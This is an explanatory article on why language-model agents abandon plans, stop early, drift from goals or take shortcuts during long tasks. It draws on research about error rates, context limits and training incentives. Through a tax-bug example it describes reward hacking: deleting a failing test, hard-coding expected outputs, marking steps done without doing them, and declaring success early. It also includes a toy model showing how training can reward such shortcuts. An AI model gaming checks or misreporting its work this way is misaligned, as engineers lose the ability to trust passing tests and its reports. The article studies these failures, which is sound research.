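# Why language model agents abandon plans or take shortcuts during long tasks

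## What plans, long tasks and shortcuts mean for a language model agent

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a record of the work so far, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again. People use agents to repair software, research a topic or write documents, and some of these tasks take hundreds of actions. During long tasks, agents often depart from what the user wanted. They drop steps of their plan, stop before the work is finished, switch to another goal, or satisfy an automatic check without doing the work it was meant to verify. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes models that solve hard problems in a single step but often fail to complete long tasks, even with supporting software. These failures may come partly from limits in the models'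 abilities and partly from habits they acquired in training.

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes charges sales tax twice when a customer changes the delivery address during checkout. The software has thousands of files and a suite of automatic tests. The shop's engineer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent's instructions contain the four-phase plan that *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) takes as the standard for such work: find the relevant code (navigation), write a new test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch), and run that test and others on the edited code (validation).

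### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Engineers call the ordinary code around it the harness. The harness runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and manages what it reads. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's programming agent, uses the word in this sense. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the harness for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

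For the tax bug, the harness would first assemble a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions, a few facts about the computer, and the engineer's request. The model's reply contains either a request for a tool call or a message to the user. The first reply might request a search of the code for "tax". The harness runs the search, adds the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The model might next request to open the checkout file, and later to edit it. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the engineer and hands back control.

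Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. Over three turns with tool calls, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests. In a fourth turn, which contains only text, it reports that all three tests pass.

A run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, whether or not the bug is fixed. "Next I will run the tests", with no tool call attached, ends the run just as a true report of success does. Anthropic's software for building agents labels a run that finishes normally a "success", and a developer who wants the harness to check the work at that point has to add the check. Developers can also end runs early by capping the number of turns or the cost. A cap of two turns would have stopped Anthropic's small example before the edit. A run stopped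 by a cap gives no evidence about when the model would have chosen to stop.

The model keeps no separate memory of the run between replies. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so its only record of the run is the prompt.

### Tokens, the context window and compaction

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Instructions, tool descriptions, file contents and command outputs all count toward this limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a size of 1 million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

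During a long run, a prompt that starts at L tokens and grows by an average of d tokens per step reaches L + nd tokens after n steps. If the shop's agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, it would fill a 200,000-token context window after 90 steps and a million-token window after 490. One big log file could fill either window sooner.

Before that happens, the harness usually compacts the history by replacing older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the model itself can write this summary. Claude Code then continues from the summary and the five files it accessed most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The same article warns that a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Instructions from early in the conversation are at particular risk. If the shop's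 engineer wrote at the start that other programs depend on the tax module and its interface must not change, that sentence may be gone by step 100. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

It can be hard to find out what a summary kept. OpenAI describes the item its compaction service returns as opaque and not meant for human interpretation, so an observer cannot read it to check whether it still contains the plan.

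Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, even when everything fits in the context window. Engineers call this effect context rot, and it is more gradual in some models than in others. Models also differ in whether they are told how much context remains. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 receives a count of its remaining tokens after each tool call, but Claude Opus 5.5 does not.

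### Why nothing enforces a plan

The four-phase plan for the tax bug is a few lines of text near the top of the prompt. Liu and colleagues call such a plan advisory. The harness will run an edit to the tax code whether or not a reproduction test exists. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and after fifty steps the plan is followed by a lot of file contents and error messages.

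Planning tools don't necessarily make an agent follow its plan. In Codex, the model uses a tool called update_plan to record a list of steps and the status of each. A comment in *plan_tool.rs*, a source file for a tool of the same name, states that the function "doesn't do anything useful" except give the model a structured way to record a plan that other software can display. The agent could therefore mark "reproduce the bug" as complete without writing a test, and the tool would accept the entry.

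Developers have recently made such tools optional. Anthropic says its newer models track multi-step work without a written to-do list, and it leaves the list tools off by default for them. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a similar change to Codex at the end of August 2026. For very long jobs, however, OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends a detailed plan in a file, and says a plan much like its own example enabled a run of more than seven hours from a single prompt. Compaction cannot erase a file, but the agent still has to open it and act on it.

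Enforcing a plan requires code. Anthropic's harness lets developers add hooks, small programs that run at set points in the loop and can reject a tool call before it takes effect. A hook could block every edit to the shop's tax code until a failing test existed. The agent might then write a useless test to get past the hook, so the enforcement would only be as good as the condition the hook checks.

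### Three ways for a task to be long

Fixing the tax bug might mean changing a single line that a skilled engineer would need a whole day to find. An agent might find it in forty steps, most of them short searches, but read 300,000 tokens because one step opened an enormous log. The task could count as long or short, depending on whether one measures human working time, steps or tokens.

Chen and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate a task's horizon, which is the number of sequential actions it requires, with context length, which is how much text the model can attend to at once. An agent can work through a task of many steps with a small context window if its harness summarises often. The number of steps an agent takes also depends on the model. On one set of software bugs, the graphs that Liu and colleagues built from the runs contained about 86 distinct actions for the model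 Devstral-small and about 14 for DeepSeek-R1.

The time horizon, a popular measure of progress, is based on human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that an agent completes at a fixed rate, such as half of its attempts. Chen and colleagues regard it as contested whether these figures are comparable across generations of models and whether they carry over from benchmarks to messier work. Human time is also the least precise of the measures for explaining failures. A small chance of error at each action should matter more as steps increase, and fading recall should matter more as tokens increase, but human time combines both effects with the difficulty of the task.

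### Two kinds of training

A language model is first trained to predict text. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next in a huge collection of writing and code. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The trained model continues a text as similar texts tend to continue. An agent's history is also a text, and its next action is the continuation, so anything earlier in the run, including mistakes, can affect what the model does next. Anthropic points out that short sequences are typically more common than long ones in training data, which leaves models with less practice at linking information across a very long context.

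The other kind is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check scores each attempt. For software, the check is often a test suite, with a reward R of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable, which raises the average R.

In this simple form, the reward depends only on how the attempt ends. An attempt at the tax bug that skips the reproduction test and passes earns the same 1 as an attempt that goes through all four phases. A wrong patch also earns a 1 if the tests are too weak to catch it. When an attempt has hundreds of actions, a single pass or fail reveals little about which ones helped. Chen and colleagues find that this problem appears throughout the literature on long tasks and that researchers respond by rewarding intermediate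 steps.

### Four departures, and some good reasons to depart

An agent departs from its plan when it skips or reorders steps. Liu and colleagues show two runs that failed to fix their bugs. In one, the agent went directly from reading code to patching it and submitted the patch without testing it. In the other, the agent spent four steps trying to reproduce the bug before looking at the relevant code.

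Early stopping means ending a task, or declaring it finished or impossible, while work remains and the agent has the resources to continue. The shop's agent might correct the tax calculation for domestic orders but not foreign ones, then report that the bug is fixed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapping up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit. The informal name for this behaviour is "context anxiety", which doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

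In goal drift, the agent keeps working but gradually shifts to a different goal. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug that charges customers double tax might open the checkout code, find it untidy, and forty steps later be reorganising the whole module without having fixed the bug. Each step may look reasonable given the one before it, so it is hard to attribute the drift to a single action.

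Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. The agent could delete the failing test, or write code that recognises the test's sample order and returns the expected total. The name comes from training, where the check produces a reward, but the behaviour matters just as much in use, when an engineer sees only that the tests pass. A wrong patch that passes a weak test is not reward hacking if the agent was honestly trying to fix the bug. Chen and colleagues note that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for testing agents, reflects weak tests or leaked training data, and the pass rate alone cannot distinguish those cases from shortcuts.

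One run can contain several of these behaviors. An agent that skips validation and announces success has both dropped a step and stopped early. Another might go through every phase of its plan and still write a patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem.

Departing from a plan is sometimes good judgement. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, where the bug report probably contained enough to locate the fault, and kept closer to the plan on harder ones. They also found bugs that agents fixed only when the instructions contained no plan. In the cases they inspected, the agent with a plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then got stuck trying to make it pass. The model may have seen the correct patch in training, as Liu and colleagues point out, which weakens this evidence. Still, the deviations counted in a later section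 are not all failures. One way to judge the change of plan on the tax bug is to ask whether the engineer would have approved it after seeing what the agent had seen.

### Capacity limits and trained tendencies

A capacity limit is a failure that persists under every reasonable change of prompt, budget, harness and incentive that leaves the model's skills unchanged. A trained tendency is a learned disposition to act one way even though the model can act another way. Researchers try to tell the two apart by elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or light further training to try to get a model to show what it can do.

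Under these definitions, a single prompt change that makes a failure disappear is enough to show that a capacity limit did not cause it. But a claim that a model cannot do something is always provisional, because nobody can try every reasonable change.

Some failures involve neither a capacity limit nor a tendency. If compaction deleted the engineer's instruction about the tax module's interface, the agent broke a rule that it could no longer read. A better harness would fix this without any change to the model, so it isn't a capacity limit, and it need not involve a tendency either. According to Chen and colleagues, one of the most important open problems in the field is how much of the ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

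A single failure can also involve both a lack of ability and a habit learned in training. An agent that skips the reproduction test for the tax bug may be unable to write a test that triggers the fault. Such tests are hard to write, and Liu and colleagues saw several models get them wrong. Or the agent may write a good test whenever the engineer insists, but otherwise leave it out because training rewarded attempts without one. Both causes are present if the agent succeeds at such tests only half the time, so that attempts without them tended to score better in training, and it now skips them even on bugs where it would have succeeded. In that case, firmer instructions would recover some of the missing tests, but the rest would require a more capable model.

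## What mathematical models predict about long tasks

An agent can fail a long task even if it has the skill for every step and has learned no bad habits. If it occasionally makes a mistake, and any single mistake ruins the result, it will almost always fail a long enough task. Mathematical models make this explanation precise enough to test. They also show how training could turn a low success rate into a habit of taking shortcuts.

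### A constant chance of error at each step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. Assume that p stays the same throughout the run, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps right with probability pᵗ. The length H at which the success rate has dropped to s satisfies pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

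H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). An agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. If fixing a shop's tax bug takes 40 steps, the first agent succeeds 67% of the time and the second 96%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score but makes the achievable task ten times longer. The paper offers the formula only as an illustration. In its experiments, accuracy fell as runs went on, partly through self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after reading its earlier ones.

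Agents also repair some of their mistakes, so models that assume they never do are too pessimistic. An agent that breaks the tax module with a typing error will usually see an error message and fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds recovery to the model, using the probabilities at each step that a sound run picks up an error (q), that a run with an error recovers (r), and that a run with an error fails for good (b). If q is 0.03, b is 0.05, and agents never recover, 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. Halving q raises this to 31%. Keeping q at 0.03 but giving the agent a 50% chance per step of repairing an existing error raises it to 77%.

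Real agents do seem less likely to succeed after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for GPT-4 in SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. This could be because one error makes the next more likely, or because the edits that fail once are mostly the hard ones.

The constant-error model predicts that if all steps are equally hard, the logarithm of the success rate should fall in a straight line as the number of steps increases. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older language models on artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain with tool calls. Geometric decay, the pattern that pᵗ describes, fitted better than a linear decline or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer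 runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, whereas with a constant p it would stay the same.

That fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the agent makes new errors more often as the task goes on. In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent applies a series of edits to a string, and one wrong edit spoils every later answer, so accuracy could fall even if the rate of new errors stayed constant. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update against the state just before it, whether or not that state was correct. Accuracy still fell, so their result is stronger evidence against a constant error rate.

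### Half-lives and a falling failure rate

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures task length in human time instead of steps. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rate (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a simpler curve fitted METR's data about as well. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life.

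On this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. For 99% reliability, the predicted ratio is about 1/70, so the longest task for the same agent would take less than a minute.

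Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a blog post drawing on its author's experience at METR, accepts random failure as part of the explanation but disputes that the failure rate is constant, because the rate falls over the course of a task when the fit allows it to vary. It also notes that agents have different time horizons in different domains, which a simple version of the model cannot explain.

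A single failure rate per minute of human working time cannot describe both software engineering and document processing. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

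In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis based on the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every language model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

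The value of k strongly affects how long a task an agent can complete reliably. With k = 0.6, an agent's 99% horizon (the longest task it completes 99% of the time) is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon. This estimate is uncertain, because METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer.

### How mixed difficulty imitates improvement

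The average failure rate can fall during long tasks even if no agent becomes more dependable. For example, if 1,000 runs are split evenly between easy tasks with a 0.1% chance of error per step and hard tasks with a 3% chance, and one error ends a run, the hard runs tend to end sooner. Easy runs then make up more of those remaining, so the average failure rate falls.

| Steps completed | Easy runs left | Hard runs left | Average error rate at the next step |
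|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.55% |
| 50 | 476 | 109 | 0.64% |
| 100 | 452 | 24 | about 0.25% |
| 200 | 409 | 1 | 0.11% |

Each run keeps the error rate it started with, but the average rate falls because the hard runs end early, leaving mostly easy ones. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains that this happens with any two constant rates, and that the average moves toward the lower one. Ord raised this possibility in his original essay, noting that tasks probably differ in difficulty per minute.

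Mixing unlike cases distorts other figures too. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate for eight-step tasks. An agent with that reliability at every step would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The 42% makes sense only as an average over models and tasks with very different error rates, some close to zero.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot show how the failure rate changes during a task, no matter how much data it is based on. The curves that earlier analysts read as a falling rate could also come from tasks in which the rate stays constant or even rises as the agent works. Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task.

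Suppose an agent completes 60-minute tasks half the time. If its failure rate is constant throughout a task, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one 60-minute run, so there should be a 50% chance that both succeed. If most of the risk comes early, two runs go through the riskiest part twice, so the task must be shorter than 30 minutes to keep that chance at 50%. If the risk grows during the task, the task can be longer than 30 minutes. Scaled to this example, Zhao's median estimates of this task length for the strongest models are about 42 minutes in one release of METR's data and 46 in the other, which suggests a rising failure rate.

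The evidence that the failure rate rises is less solid than the evidence that the earlier argument for a fall was mistaken. No model's results pointed clearly to a falling rate. In the first release, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising rate, but in the second, none of the results for the ten strongest did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao's method also assumes that repeated runs fail independently and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and these data can't confirm either assumption. The apparent rise might only mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. If the failure rate still fell within a single task of even difficulty, a mix of easy and hard tasks could not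 explain the fall.

### Choosing one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that mistakes come from how agents choose actions, whereas the constant-error model treats them as random slips. In their account, an agent that reasons step by step follows a greedy policy, meaning it scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one. With the tax bug, editing the first file that mentions tax may look more like progress than writing a reproduction test, even if the test would have led to the right file.

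A greedy agent, which always takes the action it scores highest, can provably do arbitrarily badly. If it scores action A above action B, one can construct a world where A leads to a dead end and B leads, one step later, to a reward of any size. The agent takes A and gets nothing. This is a worst-case result, because the world is designed to exploit the agent's scores. If the scores reflected the long-run consequences of each action, the greedy choice would be the best one. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models score actions that way.

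Wang and colleagues used questions about knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. To answer a question, the agent follows a series of links, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each link always leads to the same place, and each question came with a piece of the graph containing a path to the answer. This ruled out bad luck and missing information as causes of failure. They kept the language model fixed (Llama 3.1 8B by default) and changed only how the agent chose its next link.

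The researchers compared greedy choice with three alternatives. Beam search keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by their scores so far. Lookahead simulates a few steps beyond each option before choosing. FLARE, their own method, simulates more widely and uses the language model to compare the simulated paths. It then takes one step and plans again. The experiments included traps, which are first links that score well but lead away from the answer.

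| Measure | Greedy choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The greedy agent typically made a mistake within its first two steps and almost never recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the strategies did equally well, so the first step accounted for much of the difference between them. Beam search chose the trap even more often than the greedy agent did, which suggests that considering more options doesn't help if the agent judges them by the same short-sighted scores.

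Lookahead also has limits. An agent that simulates k steps can miss a consequence that appears at step k + 1. FLARE's remaining failures came mainly from searching too little, repeating steps or stopping before reaching an answer. Lookahead also requires a way to simulate an action's effects. A programming agent can test an edit on a copy of the code, but it cannot easily predict the results of a week of further changes.

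Because the language model stayed the same, the failures that lookahead removed were not due to limits in the model's capacity. Training may achieve something similar without a search at each step. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, a standard agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and the same kind of agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. An agent trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4%, which fits poorly with the claim that step-by-step reasoning is structurally unable to plan. The greedy account would also be doubtful for any task where first errors came no earlier than expected by chance, or where accurate lookahead made no difference.

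### When a shortcut pays better

None of these models explains why an agent would cheat or give up on purpose. A toy model of reward, with invented numbers, shows how training could teach it to. Suppose that each attempt in training earns 1 if it passes an automatic check and pays 0.2 per million tokens. The average net reward is then

net reward = chance of passing − 0.2 × tokens in millions.

In a simple example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for passing a test and loses 0.2 for every million tokens it uses. Honest work uses 1 million tokens and passes 30% of the time, for an average net reward of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test's sample order, uses 0.2 million tokens and passes 50% of the time, for an average of 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. Training that raises the average reward will favour the shortcut once the agent has found it. Removing the token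 penalty wouldn't change this, because the shortcut also passes more often.

If better checks caught 90% of the shortcuts that would have passed, the shortcut's pass rate would drop to 5% and its net reward to 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, less than the net reward for honest work. With these numbers, honest work has the higher net reward once the checks catch more than 72% of these shortcuts. Making the agent more skilled could have the same effect. If honest work passed 70% of the time, its net reward would be 0.50, higher than the shortcut's even with the weak check. An agent can therefore learn to take shortcuts during training because it isn't good enough at the real task.

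An agent that quits immediately gets no reward and no token penalty. Quitting scores higher on average than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below a threshold set by the token penalty. This threshold is 20% for an attempt of 1 million tokens. Longer tasks lower the chance of success and raise the threshold. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right, uses 2,000 tokens per step and spends its full budget even on failed attempts. Beyond about 960 steps, it would score higher by quitting at the start, even though it would complete a task of that length 38% of the time. Training on this reward could teach an agent to stop early on tasks it could often finish.

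The toy model predicts that agents trained with stricter checks will take fewer shortcuts, and that agents trained without a penalty for length will give up less often. If researchers changed these parts of the reward and the behaviour stayed the same, something else would have to be the cause. Researchers can test the first prediction using measurements of reward hacking if they know which checks the model faced in training.

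### Five hypotheses about long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* starts from the premise that developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, since short tasks are easier to create and cheaper to run. It then examines what makes long tasks hard for models trained this way.

The first hypothesis is that long tasks require more judgement. A one-minute programming task usually has a clear right answer, while an eight-hour task involves design choices that are hard to score. The second is that long tasks require specialised knowledge. METR avoids long tasks that can easily be split into short ones, and many of its long tasks involve cryptography or machine learning. According to the post, missing knowledge probably doesn't explain METR's results, because language models know a lot about those fields, but it could matter more for long tasks in other fields.

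Both hypotheses would be weaker if agents failed just as often on long tasks that required neither judgement nor expertise. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Length alone was therefore enough to cause failure, though this weakness may matter less for newer agents. Models that reason before answering did far better in a version with many steps in a single turn, where GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

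The third hypothesis is that agents fail at random, as in the constant-error model. If random errors explained every failure, repeated runs of the same task should often have different outcomes. But according to an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, all of an agent's runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Success seems to depend heavily on the particular task, and less on chance than this hypothesis implies.

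The fourth hypothesis is that long runs are unfamiliar to the model because its training included few texts that were so long or contained so much of its own output. This hypothesis also covers self-conditioning. The author expects simple versions of it to fail but thinks a more sophisticated one may be important. The hypothesis would be less likely if training on long runs, or correcting the errors in the model's history, did not improve its performance at step 500.

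The last hypothesis, which the author considers neglected, is that long tasks require agents to manage time and other resources. A person with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to decide how long to spend on each idea and when to drop one. Language models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with failing approaches. To test this hypothesis, researchers could give an agent an accurate clock, a count of its remaining budget and a schedule for dividing it up. If the agent followed the schedule and still failed just as often, poor time management would not explain its failures.

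## Experiments that change the history an agent reads

During a long task, an agent's history gets longer and usually contains more of the agent's own mistakes. Either change could explain why accuracy falls, and researchers cannot separate their effects in ordinary runs because both grow together. To do so, they give a model an invented history of its work, with as many mistakes as they choose, and measure what it does next.

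### A running total with a rewritten past

Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-total task, which they designed to test execution, or carrying out a plan, separately from planning and knowledge. Someone booking a flight has to decide what to compare, which is planning, and then look up and combine each fact, which is execution. In the running-total task, the prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The word named at each turn is the plan, and the dictionary holds all the knowledge required, so the model only has to look up the word's number and add it to the total.

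Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. A model that receives these words in turn should answer with the running totals 88, 57 and −7. The researchers could replace the 57 in the history with 60. The model would then read what looks like its own mistake, and the correct answer to "doubt" would become −4, because the researchers score only the latest update.

The researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the whole history is correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the history's length. The length stays the same as the share of wrong answers rises, so any further drop must come from the errors.

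Both effects appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models, when the models answered without reasoning first. With a correct history, accuracy on turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers injected more errors into the history. A model that corrected a false total would also count as wrong, but this can hardly explain the result. Without reasoning, even much larger models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one reply, so the tested models were not recomputing the total from a hundred numbers.

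Larger models handled long histories much better. Three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations of text. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely, and larger models are better at predicting likely continuations.

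The models were weakest at keeping a value up to date while doing something else. When the researchers tested looking up a number and adding two numbers as separate tasks, the models were almost perfect over long runs. When a model received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look the number up.

### What removed the effect

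Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. These models were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model mostly started fresh on each turn. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

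Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from making more errors after reading errors, even when the history included worked reasoning. The models copied the format of their earlier answers as well as the mistakes, and when those answers contained no reasoning, they stopped reasoning altogether, despite an instruction to reason.

The researchers also told models to recheck the previous total before each update. This helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks used so many tokens that the context windows filled sooner, and performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the checks. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

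Showing the model only its most recent turns, called a sliding window, worked better, and Gemma3 12B did better with smaller windows. This method suits the running total because the model needs only the latest total from the past. But an agent fixing the shop's tax bug might need an instruction from the first message, and a sliding window would delete it along with the mistakes.

For the strongest models of 2025, the researchers measured only how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 handled more than 2,100, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. These scores don't measure self-conditioning, because a single turn has no earlier answers for the model to imitate. Sinha and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, but nobody appears to have published scores for newer models on the same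 task.

Newer models still fail many long tasks of other kinds. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. On average, 88% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs that reached a segment passed it, compared with 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. At these rates, 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs and 16% of GLM-5.3-Flash's passed all six segments. We can't tell from these averages whether mistakes in one segment caused mistakes in the next.

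### A counter that fails when text is added

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separates several skills within one long task. The model keeps a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. For each record, it writes how many records it has received so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead of the sum.

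Serval ran Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off 20 times on each of two machines. The model's own answers stayed in its history, whether right or wrong. The counter was correct on all 16,000 lines, and errors in the code and sum stayed rare. Recognising duplicates got harder, with the chance of a first mistake rising from about 0.2% per record in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

That rise occurred because the model missed duplicates from 150 or 300 records back, which could only occur late in a run, and began to report new codes as duplicates. On one machine, there was one false alarm in the first half of the runs and 39 in the second. The model got no worse at spotting duplicates from 5 or 40 records earlier, so the rise does not mean that the same job became harder with time.

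Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before each record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one of them 63% of lines had the wrong count. Errors in the code and sum barely changed (0.58% of records with the block and 0.77% without it). A list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, reduced mistakes about duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run, by about record 18 in half of them.

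To find out where the count came from, Serval changed one earlier answer so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval added a line stating the true count before every later record, the model returned to the correct count within two records in all 20 runs.

A further experiment combined the irrelevant block with different kinds of reminder over 200 records.

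| Text added before the records | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block only | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Block, and the true count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Block and the true count every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

In 5 of the 15 runs that received a single reminder, the counter never became correct again. The constant reminder worked, but it relied on the experimenter to supply the true count, and an agent's harness often has no independent record of the correct value.

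Serval and Sinha et al. agree that a model can keep performing a simple operation correctly while losing a value it has to carry forward, and that it builds on whatever its history contains. But they measured different kinds of failure. Serval's experiment shows that an old error survives. After Serval's change, the model added 1 correctly each time, so the scoring used by Sinha et al. would have marked every later step as right. Sinha et al. found that old errors make new ones more likely.

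The running total also declined without any added text, but the counter did not. Serval attributes this difference to the counter being an easier task, since adding 1 requires no lookup and almost no arithmetic. The ledger results come from a single family of models without thinking, so they may not hold for newer agents.

### Length and irrelevant text on their own

Concern about long inputs is older than language model agents, and Serval traces it through several studies. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that how well models use information depends on its position in the input. Other researchers found that irrelevant sentences reduce accuracy. Studies including *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the company Chroma, found that accuracy on a fixed task fell as the input got longer. Du and colleagues found in 2025 that length alone hurts performance, even when the extra text is blank space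 and the model retrieves the relevant facts perfectly.

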